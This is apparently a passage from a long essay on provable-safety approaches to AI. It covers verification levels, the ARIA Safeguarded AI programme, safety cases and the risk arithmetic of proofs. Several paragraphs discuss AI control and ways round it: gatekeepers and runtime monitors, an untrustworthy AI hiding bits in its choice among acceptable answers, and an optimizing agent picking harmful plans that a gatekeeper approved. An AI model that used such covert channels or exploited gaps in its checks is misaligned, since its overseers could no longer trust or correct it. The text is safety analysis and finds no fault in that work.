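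Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For world models, level 0 is no model, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model that experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm, which uses many weighted theories, would belong around level 2. Level 5 requires the specification to hold in every possible world. That can work for a rule such as "never send more than ten commands a second", but the Heaven or Hell problem rules it out for most rules about consequences. Specifications have a similar scale, which ends at level 7 with a complete description of everything people might want, and verifiers have the most detailed scale.

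| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests |
| 3 | Fills in test templates with random values |
| 4 | Generates new tests from the system's responses |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states to choose tests |
| 6 | Would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6 |
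| 8 | Also limits how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues count only verifier levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. For formal proofs they consider level 9 enough, because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof. But a high verifier level cannot make up for a low level elsewhere, since a flawless proof based on a poor simulator guarantees only what happens in that simulator.

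Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million, this bound is about 99% for 10,000 steps and 37% for a million. They suggest deploying a system for a short time and verifying it again before each extension. That makes each proof easier, but 100 runs of 10,000 steps are together as risky as one run of a million, unless someone improves the model between runs. Estimating ε also requires evidence about the world, because a proof inside the model can't establish it.

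### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In their plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only this code. Drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA would also require a proof before acting. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most deployed programs would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify.

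This plan is attractive because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. The claim that nothing else would work rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every mathematical world satisfying certain axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, it must fail in at least one such world. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that there must be a way to violate the property, and that a powerful AI may find it.

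This is correct for a fully described machine with finitely many states. Someone could in principle list every state the machine can reach, and the list would either contain a violation or amount to a proof of safety. But one kilobyte of memory already has about 10^2466 possible states, so people may fail to find a proof even when the machine is safe. The argument is weaker still for a machine in surroundings that the axioms only partly describe. If the axioms don't mention stairs, nobody can prove that the robot will never fall down them, even if the real warehouse has only one floor. Tegmark and Omohundro give a good reason to want proofs of safety when attackers are powerful, but they do not show that every system without a proof is unsafe.

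### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics think that computer science ruled out such proofs long ago. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that the same limit applies to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

No checker can always tell whether a control program will ever send the command "open the valve". If we take a program that never sends this command and add the command at the end, the new program sends it if and only if the original stops. A checker that always worked could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

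Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether programs behave safely, but people can still prove properties of a particular program, as seL4's developers did. A checker can also be safe without being right about every program, as long as it rejects any program it cannot prove safe. The simplest version would reject any program that contains the valve command. It would never approve a dangerous program, but it would reject some harmless ones that never reach the command.

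Omohundro replies to critics that engineers can design systems whose safety can be proved. If the AI has to submit a proof with its program or plan, the checker only has to go through the proof line by line, which always finishes. Undecidability is therefore not a serious objection to either proposal, though it does mean that nobody can count on verifying whatever software an AI produces.

### Proofs about a model and facts about the world

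The more serious objections concern the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that biology and society have no complete set of formal rules. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified properties of its landing software, but no proof covered the landing itself. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

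Dickson argued that predicting precisely whether a new virus harms people would require simulating the entire human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to measure the body's starting state in enormous detail.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as its errors are on the safe side. Suppose the warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and takes half a second to brake to a stop, and no person moves faster than 3 metres per second. While the robot brakes, it covers 0.5 metres and a person covers at most 1.5. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 2 metres, it won't touch anyone while it's moving, and nobody has to predict where people will walk. But if the model has to allow for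 someone sprinting at 10 metres per second, the robot must brake whenever someone comes within 5.5 metres, and it could hardly use a busy aisle.

Ammann's reply works where people know a limit on an action's effects that holds in every case and still leaves the system room to act. Nobody knows such a limit for how a chatbot's answer will affect its readers, and Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots. She recommends it for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Her reply answers Dickson for those fields, but she largely concedes his point for the others.

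The same narrowing happened in the dispute over DNA. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, said that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had only meant a machine that provably makes only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. That is far more feasible, but their paper had also asked that AI systems produce no biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". With an approved list, the board judges which sequences are safe, and the proof does not cover whether the board is right.

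*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes AI researcher Ben Goertzel's earlier worry that the next revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories seem completely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They add that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. Such missing facts are a much bigger problem for the framework than new physics.

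### Has the framework only moved the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as part of a wider set of methods. His main objection to the framework is that it moves the problem into the world model, because someone has to show that the model matches reality before anyone can rely on the proof. He would rather spend that effort on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen.

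Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so that regulators and outsiders can challenge them. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weak, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it approves. The attacker's model also doesn't have to be human-readable.

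The point about explicit assumptions is sound, but it doesn't determine how safety researchers should spend their time. The formal model of the Wi-Fi handshake was public for 12 years before researchers looking for attacks noticed what it left out. Explicit assumptions help only if people examine them, and that work is very similar to the threat modelling Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

Advocates of the framework also want a monitor to catch errors while the system runs. The monitor compares what happens with what the world model predicts, and switches control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. Ammann describes a version in which the verifier checks only that the main controller will stay in states from which the backup can recover for the next two steps or so. This makes the proof much easier, but someone has to know which states are recoverable and provide a backup that is safe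 in all of them. Many theorems about learning agents assume this kind of prior knowledge. A monitor also can't prevent an accident if the accident is the first sign of an error.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that large networks are impossible to reason about. Even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for verification tools, and a proof that treats its rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, so they place a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world. The network can run any computation, but its output takes effect only if the gatekeeper accepts a proof about that output.

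An untrustworthy AI might still hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. With 1,024 acceptable answers, the choice could carry 10 bits. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have a single correct answer, though, and she would accept a limit on the number of bits instead.

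Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can replace machine learning, and expects networks to keep outperforming it at the tasks networks do best. Tegmark and Omohundro believe that networks are powerful because of how they learn, and that once someone has extracted the algorithms a network has learned, ordinary code could run them just as well. Nobody has yet done this for anything like a modern language model.

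Dickson raised a further problem, that a customer cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of her is the one the proof covers. Ammann proposes combining proofs with cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. She lists the problem as needing further work in her May 2026 thesis for a British research programme, *Safeguarded AI*.

### How ARIA's programme changed course

That programme has been the largest practical test of these ideas. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, started it in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director, and it is due to end in late 2027. Its budget is £59 million, according to the programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. According to Ammann, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build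 a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

In April 2025 ARIA funded nine teams to develop such guarantees for practical applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). Seven months later, it cancelled the part of the programme that would have built specialized AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work to tools for modelling and proof.

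In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems. It wrote that rapid AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers no protection if people can run the model without it. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, now considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and has made cybersecurity the programme's first priority.

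ARIA cancelled the round that would have tested the framework on a larger scale, so the change of course is not evidence that the framework fails in the open world. One of the earlier teams, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems. Some of the theoretical work has ended, including a project by Kosoy that ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as closed.

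Much of Dickson's objection does not apply to cybersecurity, because the relevant world is mostly software and hardware that people designed. The programme's call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), concentrates on attacks that work only by sending data to a computer. It leaves out deception of employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA cites an estimate that purely digital attacks cause 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so stopping all of them would still leave most of that cost for other defences to address.

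ARIA has since chosen eight projects, with £22 million in funding. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call sets out eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to review the results. The programme's website does not list any results from these projects yet.

The verified components already in use are conventional software, such as the seL4 kernel and the cryptographic code in Firefox and Linux. The best-known test of such software on a vehicle is HACMS, an American military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Its engineers built verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. This is strong evidence that proofs can keep intruders out of a vehicle's computers, but not that anyone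 can prove what a learning system will do while flying the vehicle.

### Do cheaper proofs solve the specification problem?

Proofs like these used to take an enormous amount of labor. ARIA puts the effort for seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon reduce this labor, partly by dividing proofs into smaller steps. If each further symbol doubles the number of candidates, a blind search for a proof of 100 symbols must check about 10^30. Searching separately for two halves of 50 symbols takes only about 2 × 10^15 checks, provided that someone can guess the right intermediate statement.

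Their prediction has held up well. A 2025 benchmark tested whether ordinary language models could write programs with proofs for 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming. Since then, AI systems have written and verified lean-zip, and Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

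However, every task in that benchmark came with a specification. Making proofs easier to produce helps show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what people need. Ammann (2026) acknowledges in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". She notes in her thesis that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, so ARIA also funds tools that help people write and examine them.

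Proofs that take little work to produce help indirectly. Engineers can correct a specification and have a new proof soon afterwards, which weakens De Millo and colleagues' complaint that proofs apply only to old versions of a program. They can also look for omissions in the specification by switching off a feature and checking whether the program still passes verification, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. Doing this for every feature would once have taken far too much work. The test can reveal that a specification omits something the program does, but not that both the program and the specification fail to account for a danger in the world.

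AI can also suggest specifications, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose using it to criticize drafts and find cases where two drafts differ. In another of their examples, which is riskier, an AI reads an old program, infers what it was meant to do, and writes a verified replacement. If the AI mistakes a bug for intended behaviour, the proof will confirm that the new program has the same bug.

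## How much confidence should a proof add?

Even with the right specification and a valid proof, engineers have only a conditional statement: if the assumptions hold, the system is safe enough. Whoever decides whether to switch the system on needs to know how likely an accident is overall. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that connects the two. They were writing about physics experiments, but it applies to any argument that a disaster is unlikely. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

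P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

A theorem limits only P(X | A), the risk when its assumptions hold. Suppose a proof puts that risk at one in a million, the assumptions have a 90% chance of holding, and the risk is 10% if they fail. The case where they hold then adds 0.9 × 0.000001 = 0.0000009 to the total risk, and the case where they fail adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The total is about 1%, and 99.99% of it comes from the second case. Lowering the proved risk to one in a trillion would change the total by almost nothing, but raising the chance that the assumptions hold to 99% would cut it to about 0.1%.

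The proof may still have helped a lot. If the engineers had previously estimated a 5% risk even when every assumption held, their total estimate was 5.5%, and the proof has reduced it to 1%. A proof removes only the risk that exists when its assumptions hold, so it helps most when that risk was large.

### How often are careful arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

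A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. By one estimate, between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In a sample of papers from two leading journals, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

"Probing the Improbable" uses the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as its test case. It also examines the safety report for an earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which some people feared could produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A 1999 analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put that risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk it calculated.

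The argument had a gap because it relied partly on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see, and nobody would be alive to observe a world where they had. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the American collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

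P(X | not A) is the hardest number to estimate. For a learning agent, it is the risk the agent would pose without the guarantee, and a proof gives no information about that risk.

Very small probability estimates deserve particular suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40). The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such an estimate would realistically be vastly larger.

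Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in three ways: its theory is inadequate, its model is inadequate, or its calculations are wrong. A machine-checked proof mainly protects against wrong calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Checking their arithmetic by computer would not have revealed the omission.

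A second argument of a different kind can help by covering the case where the first fails. A later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate. It added that if they didn't evaporate and were dangerous, similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. For software, testing is the obvious second argument.

### What testing alone can show

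Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much confidence a period without failures should give. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an assessor began with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

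Critical systems in civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Engineers would have to test a system for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to have an even chance that it would run another billion hours without one. The requirement is still reasonable because it allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

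An assessor who already trusts the program needs to do less testing, but needs a reason for that trust. Even a perfect record for the development method justifies surprisingly little. If the method has succeeded in all of n projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92%.

Engineers can test a bridge with twice its normal load and infer that it will carry the normal one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software rarely allows this kind of inference, because a program can work on one input and fail on a very similar one. The assumption of local generalization makes some such inferences possible for learning agents. Where it holds, a good result in one state is also evidence about nearby states.

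In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that faster computers had made much longer tests possible. But with longer tests, engineers have to worry more about whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, any estimate of P(A) for a new proof is partly guesswork.

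### Treating a proof as evidence of perfection

The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The other is much simpler and doesn't depend on software.

If both channels failed once in 1,000 demands, they would usually fail together more often than once in a million, because a situation that is difficult for one channel is often difficult for the other. Multiplying the two failure rates would therefore usually give the wrong answer. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) avoid this problem by replacing the simpler channel's failure rate with the probability that the channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least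 one demand.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system fails only if both do. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about its design. For an assessor who already knows A's failure rate, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the chance that A fails on a randomly selected demand. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

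P(system fails) ≤ p_A · p_B,

where p_A is A's failure rate and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect.

Testing can provide the first number. A proof is evidence about the second, but it isn't conclusive, because B could meet its specification and still fail if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider a p_B between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for well-verified components, though they say nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

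In practice, an assessor doesn't know either number exactly. If A fails in testing, she may begin to suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that could affect both, which gives approximately

C + p_A · p_B.

With C = 10^(−5), p_A = 10^(−3) and p_B = 10^(−2), the total is 2 × 10^(−5). If a much more thorough proof lowered p_B to 10^(−4), the total would fall only by about half, because C would still be 10^(−5). Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues returned to this difficulty in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, since the product rule doesn't make an assessor's beliefs about the two channels independent.

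Testing B without seeing a failure can also raise confidence that it is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues studied this effect in detail in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*. Suppose a proof leaves an assessor 90% sure that B is perfect, and any fault would cause a failure once in 1,000 demands on average. After 5,000 demands without a failure, she should be about 99.9% sure. But if the fault would cause a failure only once in ten million demands, she should still be about 90% sure.

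For AI, the obvious candidate for channel B is a small gatekeeper or shutdown module, because nobody could plausibly claim that a network with billions of parameters is perfect. But even a perfect monitor is of little use if it checks the wrong thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data and triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays. The data were correct, and the pilots needed the displays because the aircraft was stalling. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the monitor had worked as its designers specified.

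### Recording doubts in a safety case

A safety case can show people what to investigate, which they can't learn from a single value for P(A). It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence such as a test, an inspection or a proof.

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and reviewing assurance cases. In *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can express how much confidence a case deserves. They suggest reviewers consider the positive argument, the reasons to doubt it, and the doubts that remain.

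A specific doubt is called a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. If the claim is that an agent asks for help with every unfamiliar X-ray, a rebutting defeater might be an unfamiliar X-ray on which it didn't ask. An undercutting defeater might be that all the test images came from one hospital, which weakens the evidence without showing that the claim is false. The team has to answer each defeater, change the system, or record the defeater as a residual doubt that someone knowingly accepts. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the people building the case should also look for defeaters and write cases against their own, to counter their bias.

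*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposed measure of confidence that compares the number of resolved defeaters, or doubts about the argument, with the total. A score of eight out of ten doesn't mean 80% confidence, because one of the two unresolved doubts could be the one that matters. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calculates a probability from the parts of the argument and accounts for how far those parts depend on each other. It still treats sound logic and a thorough search for doubts as the primary tests.

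Safety cases for advanced AI have attracted much interest since 2024, but formal results play only a small part in them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal methods as one category among many. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have outlined arguments that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks or that safeguards would contain it. These arguments depend mainly on evaluations of the model and its safeguards.

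*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) comes closer to a proof because it labels some of its steps as deductive. But it also uses this label for steps where the smaller claims don't strictly imply the larger one, as long as someone could rephrase them so that they do. It concludes that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about cyber misuse. One claim in the case was that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day. The researchers assumed, for the exercise, that an unresolved doubt about the evidence was minor. They note that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how much confidence is enough.

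*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for departing from established practice, in which engineers use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life. This concern applies to theorems too, because an assumption that is true on the first day may become false when a hospital buys a new scanner or hires a new doctor.

### An audit of the mentor guarantee

The theorem in "What has been proved about agents that can ask a mentor for help?" suits an audit because Plaut and colleagues state its conditions openly. The table covers the MDP version and adds two conditions that any deployed program needs. Its entries are judgements based partly on the evidence in "How far can smoothness and mentor access be relied on?".

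| Assumption | Can anyone check it before use? | Would its failure show during use? | Who or what could make it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mentor answers every question in time | Largely, with trials | Yes, as a late or missing answer | Staff cuts, a lost connection, someone who floods the agent with unusual cases |
| The mentor follows one fixed policy | Partly, by repeating cases | Only if similar cases recur | Fatigue, new training, anyone who can persuade the mentor |
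| The agent's policy class contains the mentor's policy | No, though tests can disprove it | Sometimes, if no policy fits the answers | A designer who chooses too small a class |
| Local generalization holds with a small L | Only where experts know which differences are dangerous | Usually only through harm | A new hazard, a poor encoding, anyone who can make a dangerous case resemble a safe one |
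| The agent measures distances exactly | No, though tests can find errors | Rarely, because the agent doesn't ask | A faulty network, anyone who can alter its inputs |
| The agent observes the full state | Partly, by reviewing its sensors | Often only after an accident | A broken sensor, anyone who hides information |
| The next state depends only on the present state and action, by fixed rules | Partly, from past data | Sometimes, as a change in the data | New equipment, people who adapt to the agent |
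| Inputs are sigma-smooth, unless the Littlestone dimension is finite | Rarely | Sometimes, if the same inputs keep recurring | Anyone who can choose the agent's inputs |
| Random questions are independent of the agent's actions | Yes, by examining the generator | Sometimes, with statistical tests | A programming error, anyone who can control the generator |
| The software carries out the algorithm correctly | Largely, with formal verification | Sometimes | Developers, suppliers, intruders |

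Engineers can best check the conditions about staffing, random numbers and software. Local generalization and exact distances are the most doubtful conditions, and their failures are also the hardest to notice. If the agent mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one, it doesn't ask the mentor or learn from a bad result.

The algorithm provides a partial check because it also asks the mentor questions at random steps. In one dimension, with a million steps, d = 10 and all constants set to one, it asks about 32,000 random questions. The theorem allows the agent's default action to differ from the mentor's on about 4,400 steps, so about 140 differences should appear among the random questions. A much larger number would suggest that the policy class is wrong or that the mentor is inconsistent. But a single dangerous misjudgement has only about a 3% chance of coinciding with a random question,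 and the answers don't show whether local generalization holds.

Small doubts about many assumptions add up. If each of the ten conditions has a 95% chance of holding and they are independent, the probability that all ten hold is about 60%. If we don't know how they depend on each other, it could be as low as 50%. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% when any condition fails, the total risk is at least 4% when that probability is 60% and at least 5% when it is 50%, however small the proved risk is.

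The algorithm as written needs the length of the run in advance, but Plaut and colleagues note that a standard technique removes this requirement. The mentor's safety may matter more, though it is missing from the table. The theorem doesn't assume it, so the hospital or company that uses the agent has to establish it separately. The bound must also be small enough to be useful, and in ten dimensions it isn't for any realistic run.

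### Do proofs make people more careful or less?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider explicit assumptions a form of progress because outsiders can challenge them. An agent without a theorem may also depend on accurate sensors and a competent supervisor, possibly without anyone having written this down. The example of seL4 (see "Where do verified programs still fail?") supports their view. Its developers publish what their proofs assume, so a customer can find out that the proofs don't cover timing channels. The example of the Wi-Fi standard WPA2 (see "How were cryptographic protocols with security proofs broken?") also shows that researchers can add a missing behaviour to a model and prove that a repair works.

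The opposing view is that people stop checking once they hear that something has been proved. Customers for the VIPER chip saw advertisements for a proof that nobody had finished (see "Why did proofs about hardware miss real attacks?"). The encryption method OCB2 became an international standard with an invalid proof, and the error remained for 14 years (see "Can the proof or the program that checks it be wrong?"). These cases show that people relied too much on proofs, but not that they would have been more careful without them, because nobody can observe what a standards committee would have done with an unproved OCB2.

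Too much trust in a proof can cancel out its benefit. In the earlier example, a proof lowered the total risk from 5.5% to 1%. Suppose the company then decides it no longer needs close monitoring, which raises the risk when an assumption fails from 10% to 60%. The total risk is now about 6%, higher than before the company had the proof.

People can also have reasons to ignore an assumption they know about. For example, SafeOpt may not start with the correct bound, so an engineer using it to tune a machine may choose a bound that is too small and can still cite the theorem.

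Explicit assumptions are therefore progress only if someone has the job of checking them and the authority to stop the system. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) proposes that an organization should know, for every risk it accepts, which assumptions limit it, who is responsible for it and what would invalidate it. For the mentor guarantee, this would mean naming someone to measure the mentor's response times and retire the agent's distance measure when the scanner changes. A published theorem can't assign these responsibilities, but it does list the assumptions to start from.

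### When someone gains from a false assumption

The calculations so far treat the failure of an assumption as a random event with a fixed probability. This is reasonable for a broken sensor, but not for an attacker, who looks for an assumption that is false or can be made false. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates expected harm from misuse as the probability of an attempt, times the probability that it succeeds, times the severity. It warns that the probability of an attempt changes in response to the system and its controls, so a result holds only for the version and the level of effort that the evaluators tested.

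Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication is also invalid when there is an attacker. With p_A = 10^(−3) and p_B = 10^(−2), the product is one in 100,000, but this assumes that demands arrive at random, so that a fault in B has no effect on how often A fails. An attacker who can find any fault in B and then force A to fail defeats the system whenever B is imperfect. The probability of that is 1%, a thousand times the calculated risk. Failure-free operation is equally weak evidence here, because an attacker may not have tried yet.

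An optimizing agent can cause the same problem without hostile intention. Suppose one in every million plans that a gatekeeper approves is harmful. An agent that picks an approved plan at random has a one-in-a-million chance of picking a harmful one. If it instead compares ten million approved plans and picks the one with the highest score, about ten of those plans will be harmful. If the harmful plans score higher than the safe ones because they skip precautions, the agent will pick a harmful one almost every time.

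Proofs have an advantage over tests in such conditions, because a worst-case theorem covers every attack that its assumptions allow. The mentor guarantee for policy classes with finite Littlestone dimension holds even if an adversary chooses every input, as long as its other assumptions hold. The version for finite VC dimension requires sigma-smooth inputs, so it doesn't apply if someone can put the agent in exactly the states they want. An assessor might trust both versions about equally in a closed warehouse, but the Littlestone version deserves considerably more confidence on a public road, where strangers influence what the agent sees, although it covers fewer policy classes.
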